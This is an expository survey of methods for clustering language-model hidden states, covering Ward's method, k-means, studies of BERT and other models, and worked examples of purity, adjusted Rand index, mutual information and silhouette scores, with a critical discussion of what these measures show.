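Ward's method can miss the best split because it never undoes a merger. Suppose we want to group four points on a line, at 0, 4, 7 and 12, into two clusters. At each step, Ward's method chooses the merger that least increases the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster means. It first merges 4 and 7, which increases the sum by 4.5. Adding 0 to this pair then increases it by 20.2, compared with 28.2 for adding 12 and 72 for merging 0 with 12. The method therefore ends with {0, 4, 7} and {12},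 for a total of 24.7. The best split is {0, 4} and {7, 12}, with a total of 20.5.

K-means finds the best split if it starts from 4 and 7. If it starts from 0 and 4, it gets stuck at {0} and {4, 7, 12}, with a total of 32.7. Researchers usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest total. If the points at 0 and 4 are verbs and those at 7 and 12 are nouns, the best split has a purity of 1 and the other two have a purity of 0.75, although the hidden states are the same in all three cases.

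The algorithms also differ in how much memory and time they need. Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors make about 20 billion pairs. Dalvi and colleagues put the memory required at about 400 gigabytes. K-means needs only the distance from each vector to each cluster mean. In one comparison by Hawasly and colleagues, K-means clustered 906,000 vectors in 9 hours with 14 gigabytes of memory, while Ward's method took 14 hours and 450 gigabytes to cluster 245,000.

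K-means assigns every vector to the nearest mean, so it works best when clusters are round and similar in size. Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method to cluster BERT's activations, then assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest mean. The results were poor, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the clusters did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out examples.

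### The number of clusters and their labels

Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters per layer, as did Sajjad and colleagues, who first tried two standard criteria for choosing the number. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, was highest at only 10 clusters. With the elbow method, they looked for the number beyond which more clusters barely improve the fit, but found no such point. So they tried numbers from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a compromise between a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. The silhouette score's peak at 10 suggests that many of the 1,000 clusters have no clear gaps between them.

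Tiny clusters are a problem because they match labels too easily. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great", which counts as a perfect match for "adjective". A clustering made up of such pairs would score very well but reveal little about the model. When they repeated the analysis with 600 clusters, the trends across layers were much the same, which makes the trends more credible than the exact percentages.

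Sajjad and colleagues matched clusters with labels using the same 90% threshold as Dalvi and colleagues. The share of clusters that match differs from cluster purity. If every cluster were 89% nouns or 89% verbs, purity would be 0.89, but no cluster would match. Both measures also depend on how common each label is, so neither has a fixed chance level.

The labels may contain errors. Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. labelled their news text with automatic taggers built on BERT. The part-of-speech tagger was about 97% accurate on test data, so most labels were probably right. But it predicts labels from BERT's hidden states, so its errors may agree with the clusters.

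### Groups in BERT and its relatives

Dalvi and colleagues checked their clusters by hand as well as against standard labels. Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Most of the labels they gave described what the words mean. For instance, BERT had separate clusters for animals that live on land, in the sea and in the air.

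The annotators also judged whether a cluster would still make sense if it were merged with its nearest relative in the tree that Ward's method builds, and found that it would in 142 of 187 cases. For example, American and British rock bands could form two clusters or one. This is further evidence that the concepts in this layer don't naturally divide into 1,000 clusters.

Some clusters reflected associations that the sentences didn't contain. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "Maid", "Nanny" and a use of "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that didn't indicate anyone's gender. The researchers traced this to BERT's training data and warned that relying on such groups in loan decisions, for example, would raise concerns about bias. Clustering can't show whether BERT relies on them. The study supports the claim that hidden states are grouped, though the 87% figure is generous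 because people can find something in common in many lists of words.

Sajjad and colleagues replaced the annotators with a large set of existing labels, so they could cover seven models: two versions of BERT, a multilingual BERT, and the related models RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. The labels included shared letter sequences, capitalisation, parts of speech, grammatical roles, and the semantic categories of WordNet and a psychological word list. The share of clusters that matched at least one label, averaged over the layers, ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-RoBERTa.

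In most of the models, low layers grouped words by form, such as a shared suffix, and by dictionary meaning. Groups based on grammar were most common in layers 8 to 10 of 12. The researchers interpret this as a progression from word form to more abstract properties as the model takes in context.

The researchers give a simpler explanation for the groups based on word form. Words that share a token start with partly identical vectors, and averaging over tokens preserves that similarity. The multilingual models split words into more pieces and also had the most of these clusters, with up to 48% of clusters matching a letter sequence. So a good part of XLM-RoBERTa's high score comes from how its tokenizer splits words. Dictionary categories decline in higher layers partly because the word lists give a word the same label in every sentence, while its hidden state changes with the context.

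Between 28% and 56% of clusters, depending on the model, matched none of the labels. Many of these sensibly combined two or three categories, such as countries with the adjectives derived from them, or the past and present forms of verbs with similar meanings. Merging the finer grammatical and semantic tags into broader ones raised the overall match to between 55% and 81%. Part of this increase occurs because broad labels are easier to match, but it also suggests that unmatched clusters often correspond to human categories broader than the original labels.

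Sajjad and colleagues add that XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks even though fewer of its clusters match. Their results are evidence of grouping, but a model with more matching clusters isn't necessarily better at using language.

### The effect of fine-tuning

To compare clustering algorithms against a reference answer, Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a particular task. A model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech should organise its upper layers by those tags, so a good algorithm should recover them. The researchers used 600 clusters and a stricter threshold of 95%.

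On the same 245,000 vectors from BERT's last layer, 60% of the k-means clusters matched a tag, compared with 48% of the clusters from Ward's method. Both methods covered 60% of the tags. Ward's method produced more small clusters, and the researchers counted only clusters with more than five distinct words, which may have lowered its score. Only k-means could handle all 906,000 vectors directly. On that full set, 68% of its clusters matched a tag, and they covered 76% of the tags.

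These results support k-means as a practical substitute, but the high scores depend on fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B, which was not fine-tuned, only 27.5% of the clusters in layer 20 matched a part of speech. The study therefore supports the claim that activations form such groups mainly for models trained to recognize them.

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, found even higher matches with Ward's method and a 90% threshold. After they fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa to tag parts of speech, 87%, 83% and 86% of the last-layer clusters matched a single tag. Dalvi and colleagues found 30% for the original BERT, although they used different texts and a different number of clusters. After fine-tuning on film reviews, 78%, 95% and 94% of clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one sentiment, positive or negative. Llama-2-chat, which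 received instructions but no fine-tuning, reached 67%. There are only two sentiment labels, compared with 44 part-of-speech tags, so high matches are easier to get by chance.

A cluster can match a label and still lie right next to other clusters. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which cluster a new vector belonged to. It was almost always right in BERT's lower layers, but in the last layer its accuracy fell to 84% for the tagging model and 68% for the sentiment model. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions 99% and 94% of the time, so it mostly confused neighbouring clusters. This is consistent with the sentiment model having two broad regions that the algorithm split into 400 clusters because the researchers had set that number.

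Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters affect predictions. They subtracted the average vector of the most relevant cluster from the hidden state that RoBERTa's classifier takes as input. This changed the answer for 44% of the film reviews and lowered accuracy from 96% to 56%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed only 0.14% of answers. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, subtracting the cluster average changed 9% of answers, and subtracting a random vector changed 0.6%.

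This is evidence that the model uses something the members of a cluster have in common, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the clusters themselves. If a cluster is tight, subtracting its average from one of its members leaves the classifier very little to use, so we would expect accuracy close to chance. Subtracting a random vector is also a weak control, because in hundreds of dimensions such a vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. Subtracting only that direction might have had the same effect as subtracting the cluster average.

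### Task clusters in models that predict the next word

The studies of BERT looked at models that were already trained, while Wu and Varshney followed the clusters through training. They used a six-layer model built like GPT-2 and 50 invented tasks, each a short list of input-output pairs. An instruction made of arbitrary symbols specified which task to apply. The same input could require different outputs under different tasks, so the model had to identify the task from the instruction.

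Every few steps of training, the researchers ran k-means on the hidden states at the input token and compared the clusters with the true tasks. The match was poor at first and improved steadily, more so in higher layers. Late in training the F1 score was over 0.9, according to an earlier version of the paper, Wu and Varshney (2024). Some tasks had instructions that differed by a single word, but their hidden states mostly fell into separate clusters, so similar wording can't fully explain the result.

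For a few rounds of training, the model's clusters improved while it still got almost none of the answers right. Wu and Varshney suggest that it learned to recognise the tasks before it learned to solve them. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't show that the clusters were necessary. The researchers also predicted answers from the nearest training examples in the hidden-state space, and this worked better as training went on. It shows that an outside observer could use the grouping, but not that the model did.

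Similar clusters appeared in five large language models, including LLaMA-7B and GPT-J-6B. The data came from 16 real tasks, with 50 wordings of each instruction, and the labels were three broad categories: knowledge, linguistic and translation. F1 scores for the best layer of each model ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, though translation prompts already look quite different from knowledge questions. Results were less consistent for finer groups. When labels combined the exact input-output pair with the source of the instruction, LLaMA-7B scored 0.94 but GPT-J-6B only 0.47. The study supports the claim that activations form clusters, most convincingly in the small model, where the researchers controlled the data.

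Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *ConceptARC at Scale* to compare several possible kinds of grouping. Their data were 1,600 puzzles. In each puzzle, a model sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to new grids. A program generated each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action such as recolouring or moving them. Each puzzle also belonged to one of 16 concepts, such as "Inside and Outside".

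For each puzzle, the researchers averaged the hidden state at the end of the third example over eight sets of examples. They then calculated how often a puzzle lay closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, rather than running a clustering algorithm. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

The early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action rose from 61.6% at the start to 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector. At that layer, the model grouped the puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by the concepts the benchmark was designed around.

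Similar actions could produce similar-looking grids, so the researchers limited the comparison to puzzles that shared a type of layout and closely matched in grid size, colours and number of changed cells. Peak grouping by action fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%, while the visual measurements alone gave about 60%. This is better evidence than most clustering studies offer that the grouping comes from the model's processing and not just from the input.

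A score of 73.4% means that the wrong puzzle was closer in about a quarter of comparisons, so the puzzles clearly tend to group but are far from forming tight clusters. Stronger grouping also didn't go with better performance. VARC, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on the puzzles, scored 86.2% for grouping by action in the vectors it learned for each puzzle, but it solved only 17.6% of test grids, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link between the groups and the models' behaviour as correlational, so this study too is evidence that the groups exist, but not that the models use them.

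### When the measures disagree

The sentence study by Liu and Wu applied cluster separation, probes and attention analysis to the same data. They collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red |
| Caused motion | He pushed the cart into the garage |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book |
| Way | He fought his way to the top |

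Liu and Wu measured how well the constructions separated in BERT by comparing distances within each construction with distances between constructions. On their scale, 0 is chance and −1 is perfect separation. The best score, about −0.072 at layer 4, is close to chance, though they describe it as a peak with distinct clusters, and their two-dimensional plots do show four groups.

The probes, however, identified the construction with more than 90% accuracy from layer 2 onwards, compared with 25% by chance. They did so whether they read the hidden state of the subject, the verb, the object or the CLS token. As with the long strips, the information is present even though the data hardly cluster by it, and here it is present throughout the sentence.

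For attention, Liu and Wu added up the weights that each word received from the rest of the sentence and checked how much this total differed between constructions. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which for constructions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(m_a-m_b)^2}{s_a^2+s_b^2}$$

where $m$ is the average total and $s^2$ its variance. The differences were largest for the object, followed by the verb, and peaked in layers 4 to 7. They were small for the subject, although a probe could read the construction from the subject's hidden state just as well as from most other words. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT distinguishes the constructions by focusing on the verb and its object. The data show only that attention to these words varies with the construction. No one changed the attention weights to see whether the distinction would disappear.

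The Way construction formed the most compact group, which the researchers take as a sign that BERT treats it as a distinct schema. But all 200 of its sentences contain the word "way" after a possessive, so they would resemble each other in any case. The sudden jump in probe accuracy at layer 2 is also hard to interpret, because all the probes performed at about chance in layer 1. A probe trained on the object should already identify "way" there, and random choices among the other three constructions would bring its accuracy to about 50%. Overall, the study is good evidence that the activations contain information about the construction, but weak evidence that sentences are grouped by it.

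In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) questions the habit of picking a single best layer. Henry tested seven concepts, such as sentiment, negation and causation, in 35 models, measuring how well hidden states with and without each concept separate at each layer. Separation often rose and fell more than once across the layers. Henry calls the stretch of layers around each peak, from one low point to the next, a concept allocation zone.

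The number of zones depends on the definition, which sets no minimum height, so even a small bump counts as one. Still, if a concept separates in two parts of a model, a clustering experiment at one layer gives an incomplete account of it. Henry predicted that removing a concept would have the most effect in the middle of a zone, but the results did not support this. In some models, the layer made little difference. The August 2026 version of the paper also retracts some claims from the May version. The remaining results support the claim that information about a concept is present over a range of layers, but do not settle the claim of grouping.

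### Clusters of susceptibilities

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clusters predictions by their susceptibilities rather than by activations. A susceptibility measures how a part of the model, such as an attention head, would respond if a certain token in a certain context became slightly more common in the training data.

To estimate a susceptibility, the researchers make many small random changes to the trained model's weights $w$, while keeping the model close to its original state. For each change they record a quantity $\phi_C(w)$ associated with the component $C$. They also record $\ell_{xy}(w)$, the model's loss (its prediction error) on the token $y$ after the context $x$, and $L(w)$, its average loss over all text. The susceptibility is the negative covariance

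$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

Calculating this for every attention head gives a vector for each token in its context. The theory behind the method implies that two tokens have similar vectors if they follow their contexts because of similar patterns in the data that the model has learned.

Gordon and colleagues computed 780,000 such vectors for Pythia-14M, a very small language model, from text that included web pages, code and legal documents. They rescaled the vectors to remove a shared pattern that would otherwise have dominated the distances between them. They then linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If the members of a group have 1,000 link ends and 50 are on links that leave the group, its conductance is 0.05. Unlike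 k-means, this method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

The method produced 510 clusters. Many consisted of a single token, but it also separated different uses of the same token. For example, full stops in decimal numbers and full stops at the end of statements formed different clusters, as did asterisks for multiplication and for text formatting. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model of the same family. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are probably not specific to one small model.

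These clusters come closer than clusters of activations to showing that the model uses a grouping, because a susceptibility connects a component of the model with the model's success at a particular prediction. They show that the model's heads respond in similar ways to certain kinds of prediction, but not that the hidden states for those predictions lie close together or that later layers use any such grouping.

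## Cluster purity: calculation and limits

Cluster purity, unlike the share of matching clusters reported in many of the BERT studies, involves no threshold. For each cluster, we count the items that carry its most common label. We then add up these counts and divide by the total number of items:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the set of items in cluster $k$, $c_j$ is the set of items with label $j$, and $N$ is the number of items. Purity is the accuracy we would get by guessing every item's label from the majority in its cluster. (Some papers also describe subspaces as pure, which is a different idea.)

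### An example with twelve words

Take four nouns (river, spoon, tree, city), four verbs (eat, sing, bring, ask) and four adjectives (tall, ripe, brave, old). Suppose an algorithm sorts their hidden states into three clusters:

- river, spoon, tree, eat
- sing, bring, ask, old
- tall, ripe, brave, city

Each cluster has three words with one label and one stray, so the purity is (3 + 3 + 3)/12 = 0.75.

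Suppose a second algorithm returns six pairs instead, such as "river" with "spoon" and "tree" with "city", and never mixes two parts of speech. Its purity is 1, although it has split every part of speech in half. Inverse purity penalizes such splits by exchanging the roles of clusters and labels. For each label, we count the items in whichever cluster holds the most of them:

$$\text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

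The three mixed clusters score 0.75 again, because each holds three of the four words with its main label. The six pairs score only 0.50.

Inverse purity has the opposite fault, because a single cluster containing all twelve words would score 1. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.75 for the mixed clusters and 0.67 for the pairs. Ranking the mixed clusters higher is fair if the split into pairs is arbitrary, but inverse purity also penalizes sensible splits, such as BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money.

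Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) used two similar measures in *Scaled-up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, an earlier version of their comparison of clustering algorithms. The measures were the share of clusters that match a tag and the share of tags that those clusters cover. For a detailed grammatical scheme with 1,272 tags, 77% of the k-means clusters in BERT's last layer matched a tag, but they covered only 26% of the tags. Coverage could not have exceeded 47%, because there were only 600 clusters and each could match only one tag.

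### Purity by chance

Suppose two labels are equally common and we form clusters of five items at random. All five items share a label with probability 1/16, split four to one with probability 5/16, and split three to two with probability 10/16. The majority label therefore covers an average of (5 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 10)/16 = 3.44 items, which gives an average purity of 0.69. Random clusters of 50 items average about 0.56, random pairs average 0.75, and clusters of one item always score 1.

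Unequal label frequencies raise the score too. If 90% of the items share a label, every clustering has a purity of at least 0.9, because the most common label in each cluster covers at least as many items as the shared label does. No clustering can score below the share of the most common label, although Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a widely used textbook chapter, lists 0 as the lower bound. The chapter's example has 17 items, eight in one class, so its purity of 0.71 should be compared with a minimum of 0.47.

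One can estimate the chance level for any dataset by keeping the clusters fixed, shuffling the labels many times and averaging the resulting purities. For the twelve words, this average is 0.55 for three clusters of four and 0.64 for six pairs.

Shuffling the labels token by token can still give too low a chance level for language data, because the same words keep recurring. For example, a cluster of 200 tokens might contain only five different words, each occurring 40 times and always with the same label. If the two labels are equally common, 200 independent tokens would have an average purity of about 0.53. But only five labels are drawn independently in this cluster, one for each word, so the chance level is 0.69. In such cases, shuffling the labels among words is better than shuffling them among tokens.

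### Measures that correct for chance

The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of items instead of counting majorities. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $A$ the number that share a cluster, $B$ the number that share a label, and $T$ the number of pairs in total. If we shuffled the labels, $AB/T$ pairs would share both on average. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\frac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T}$$

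Twelve words make 66 pairs, of which 18 share a part of speech. The three mixed clusters contain 18 pairs, and 9 of these share a part of speech, compared with 4.9 expected by chance. Their adjusted Rand index is (9 − 4.9)/(18 − 4.9) = 0.31. The six pure two-word clusters score (6 − 1.6)/(12 − 1.6) = 0.42. A score of 1 means the clusters match the part-of-speech labels exactly, and 0 means they match no better than expected by chance.

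Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score based on entropy. Homogeneity measures how much the clusters reduce our uncertainty about the labels, and completeness measures how much the labels reduce our uncertainty about the clusters. With $C$ for the labels and $K$ for the clusters,

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K\mid C)}{H(K)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

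The entropy of a cluster's labels takes into account all its items, while purity counts only those with the most common label. A cluster of six nouns and four verbs has a purity of 0.6, and so does a cluster of six nouns and one word from each of four other classes. The entropy of the labels is 0.97 bits in the first cluster and 1.77 bits in the second. Rosenberg and Hirschberg give an example of two clusterings with the same F score but V-measures of 0.14 and 0.39.

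They also argue that V-measure is comparable across any number of clusters and any amount of data, but V-measure doesn't correct for chance. If we put each of the twelve words in its own cluster, V-measure is 0.61, higher than the 0.49 it gives the three mixed clusters. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, found the same problem with normalized mutual information, a close relative of V-measure. For each of various numbers of clusters, they compared 10,000 random clusterings with a fixed reference. The average score rose steadily with the number of clusters, so a random clustering with seven clusters would tend to beat one with three. The adjusted Rand index stayed close to zero throughout.

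Adjusted mutual information, which Vinh and colleagues introduced, subtracts the amount of information expected by chance. With the same denominator as before, it is

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(C;K) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\frac{1}{2}\left(H(C)+H(K)\right) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information when the labels are shuffled. The six pairs determine the part of speech completely, which amounts to 1.58 bits, but six random pairs would already share 0.86 bits with the labels. The three mixed clusters carry 0.77 bits, compared with 0.34 by chance. The scores for the twelve words are as follows:

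| Measure | Three mixed clusters | Six pure pairs | Twelve single words | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Inverse purity | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| V-measure | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the two adjusted measures give both trivial solutions on the right a score of zero. They can still give different results, mainly because the adjusted Rand index counts pairs of items, and the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. A label with 100 items accounts for 4,950 pairs and a label with 10 items for only 45, so rare labels hardly affect the index. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the labels are large and about equally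 common, and adjusted mutual information when they are unbalanced and some are rare. Part-of-speech labels are clearly unbalanced, and some are rare.

Adjusting the average doesn't make the scores fully comparable. Rosenberg and Hirschberg cite simulations in which the Rand index's chance level varied from 0.5 to 0.95, and doubt that a measure so unstable before correction behaves well afterwards. Simulations by Vinh and colleagues show that the corrected average stays near zero, but not that a score of 0.4 means the same thing in two different datasets. Romano and colleagues add that even an adjusted measure can favour clusterings with many clusters when a researcher tries several numbers of clusters and reports the best result. They recommend also dividing by the score's standard deviation under shuffling, which helps most with small datasets.

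### Names with several meanings

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses purity and inverse purity to test whether models distinguish named entities such as people, places and organizations. One name can refer to several entities. In the paper's data, "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. An entity can also have several names, as with the Māori All Blacks and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". The dataset contains 7,877 entities in about 165,000 sentences. Each sentence appears twice in the input to the five models, GPT-2 and four larger ones from Meta and Mistral, so that the hidden state at the second occurrence of a name can depend on the whole sentence.

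The researchers built the clusters from the entity labels. They averaged the hidden states of each entity, then assigned every hidden state to the nearest average. A high purity score therefore means that hidden states usually lie closest to their own entity's average, but not that an algorithm without labels would find the same groups.

With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors had an F1 score of 0.99 under this procedure, higher than any of the models, because each vector contributes to its own entity's average. If each entity has 20 random vectors whose coordinates have variance 1, the squared distance from a vector to its own average is about 0.95 × 4,096 = 3,891, and to another entity's average about 1.05 × 4,096 = 4,301. The squared distances to other averages vary by only about 29, so the vector's own average is almost always the closest. In 20 dimensions, the two squared distances are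 about 19 and 21, with a variation of about 2, so some of the thousands of other averages will be closer than the vector's own.

Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. Llama-2-7B then scored 0.91, while random vectors scored 0.01. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions instead of reducing them with the labels. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, is a better baseline because the researchers reduced it in the same way as the models. It scored 0.85, the same as GPT-2, so most of the score on the full dataset seems to come from the names themselves.

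The results for ambiguous names are more informative. FastText averaged only 0.35 across levels of ambiguity, while the best layers of the five models scored between 0.80 and 0.89. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.38 before its first layer to 0.87 after layer 8, so the context had clearly changed the hidden states. But random vectors scored 0.67 on this test, probably because each ambiguous name has only a few possible entities and so few competing averages. The models therefore beat chance, but by much less than they beat FastText.

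For entities with several names, the models' best layers scored between 0.66 and 0.84, compared with 0.61 for FastText and almost 0 for random vectors. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 0.82 at layer 7 to 0.64 at its last layer, close to FastText. The researchers suggest that predicting the next word interferes with keeping entities distinct. They repeated the analysis with the adjusted Rand index and found the same general pattern.

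They also checked whether better separation went with more accurate answers. They copied hidden states for names into a question that asked Llama-2-13B which of two entities the name meant. At the best layer, the model answered about 74% correctly, compared with 50% by guessing, so the hidden states contained information it could use. But the correlation between an entity's separation score and accuracy was only about 0.18, so how purely the hidden states clustered had little bearing on whether the model used that information.

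### Grammatical constructions and attention heads

A purity score can also measure, without linguistic labels, how reproducible a clustering is. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) studied 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa after training small added modules to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. For each construction, they estimated how much each of the model's 144 attention heads contributed to accuracy. A head's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average change in accuracy from switching it on, across many combinations of the other heads. Each construction's 144 contributions form a vector, and k-means sorted the 67 vectors into ten clusters.

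Fekete and Bjerva then ran k-means 100 more times and compared the results with a reference run, pairing each cluster with a different reference cluster. The average purities were:

| Reference run | New BERT clusters | New RoBERTa clusters | Random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

All the k-means clusters did much better than random ones, so the two models share some structure in the pattern of contributions. But a purity of 0.50 means that about half of the constructions fell outside the matching cluster when the researchers ran the algorithm on BERT again. The new BERT runs agreed with BERT's reference no better than the RoBERTa runs did. This does not seem to support their statement that independent runs do not differ significantly.

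The researchers read through the clusters to find out what they had in common. Six of the ten clusters corresponded across the models, including one for words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or a question. In BERT, however, one cluster held 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine areas of grammar.

They also switched off the ten most important heads for one construction at a time. In three of the six shared clusters, this reduced accuracy significantly more for other constructions in the same cluster than for those outside it. Among 125 random clusters, such a difference appeared only twice. But k-means had grouped the constructions by which heads matter to them, so we would expect accuracy to fall more within the cluster than outside it, whatever the constructions' grammar. The result is better evidence for the estimates of the heads' importance than for the idea that the clusters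 represent grammatical concepts.

### Labels that coincide with something else

Clusters can have high purity even if the model lacks the concept named by the labels, because items with the same label may also share a word, a topic, a length or a position. In sentences of the form "The dog chased the cat", the subject is always the second word and the object the fifth, so clustering these words by position alone would give a purity of 1 for grammatical role. If most of the praise in a dataset is about restaurants and most of the complaints are about airlines, clusters by topic will look like clusters by sentiment. So will clusters by length if complaints tend to be longer.

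Measures adjusted for chance can still give high scores to clusters based only on spelling. Suppose a dataset has 50 occurrences of "walk", 45 of them verbs, and 50 of "plan", 45 of them nouns. An algorithm that uses only spelling to put each word in its own cluster has a purity of 0.9, compared with about 0.54 when we shuffle the part-of-speech labels across all 100 occurrences. Its adjusted Rand index is 0.64, even though it puts the five noun occurrences of "walk" in the same cluster as the verbs.

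One remedy is to shuffle the labels only among occurrences of the same word. In this example, the purity then stays at exactly 0.9 in every shuffle, so word identity accounts for all of it. The same method works for topic, length and position if the researcher first sorts the items into bins by that factor. A more direct solution is to choose data in which the suspected factor is constant, as it partly is for the ambiguous names in Sakata and colleagues' study. A researcher can rule out the obvious factors in these ways, but not every possible one.

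### When low purity misleads

A concept can be present in the vectors even when cluster purity is low. In both the long, thin strips of vectors and Liu and Wu's sentences, a label was easy to read from the vectors even though they hardly clustered by it.

The number of clusters can also limit the score. With ten equally common labels and only five clusters, purity can't exceed 0.5, because only the most common label in each cluster counts toward the score. Label errors can lower purity too. If annotators mislabel 10% of the items at random, even clusters that match the true categories will score only about 0.9.

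Purity may be low simply because the labels are finer than the model's own grouping. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model that treats painters, musicians and novelists all as artists could find it useful to represent them in overlapping ways. Purity would then be low for each profession but could be high for "artist". Their data can also hide confusions. For example, the score won't show that a model mixes up Barack and Michelle Obama if only one of them appears in the dataset.

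### What a high score supports

If purity is well above what we get by shuffling labels, even when we shuffle them within words, topics, lengths and positions, that is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the concept beyond what those factors supply. The clusters are computed from the hidden states, so they can't carry more information about the labels than the hidden states do. If the clustering algorithm didn't use labels, the score also shows that the concept lines up with one of the main ways the hidden states differ, which a probe's success would not show. Both conclusions apply to the layer, model and kind of text tested, and both can be true even if later layers don't use the grouping.

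Purity can be 1 even when there are no gaps between the hidden states. For example, the hidden states of 1,000 film reviews might be spread evenly along a line from very negative to very positive, with those above the midpoint labelled "positive" and the rest "negative". K-means with two clusters would split the line at the midpoint, so each cluster would contain only one label and purity would be 1. But the reviews just above and just below the midpoint would be next to each other. Purity is calculated only from labels and cluster assignments, so detecting a gap requires measuring the distances between hidden states.

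## Silhouette scores and the number of clusters

The silhouette score is based on distances between items and needs no labels. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced it because clustering algorithms return the requested number of groups "whatever the data are like". For an item $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

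$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

An item's silhouette score is close to 1 if the item is much nearer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, 0 if it is equally far from both, and negative if it is nearer to the other cluster. An item alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The silhouette score of a clustering is the average over all items.

### A high score without a gap

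The film reviews spread evenly along a line, which gave a purity of 1, also get a high silhouette. Let the line run from 0 to 2, so that k-means cuts it at 1. A point at position $x$ in the left half has an average distance of $a = (x^2 + (1-x)^2)/2$ to its own half and $b = 3/2 - x$ to the other half. Its score is therefore

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{2x^2-2x+1}{3-2x}$$

This is 0.67 at the left end, 0.75 in the middle of the half and 0 at the cut. Averaging over the half gives

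$$\int_0^1 s(x)\,dx = 2 - \tfrac{5}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.63$$

By symmetry, the other half has the same average. If we pull the halves apart until the gap between them is as long as each half, the score rises to 0.83, but a score of 0.63 doesn't require a gap. A positive silhouette shows that items are on average nearer to their own cluster than to the next.

A single outlier can also produce a high average score. Rousseeuw gives the example of seven identical items and one far away. With two clusters, the seven score 1 and the outlier scores 0, for an average of 0.88. In transformers, the first token's hidden state is often such an outlier because its norm is much larger than the others'.

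### Real groups with a low score

The long, thin strips from earlier show the opposite error. Their two classes hardly ever overlap, but points in the same strip are typically about 11 units apart, while the strips are only 2 units apart. The true classes therefore have a silhouette of only about 0.04. The meaningless cut across both strips scores a little over 0.5, so choosing by silhouette would give the wrong clustering.

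High-dimensional data have a related problem called distance concentration. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, defines it as

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}} = 1$$

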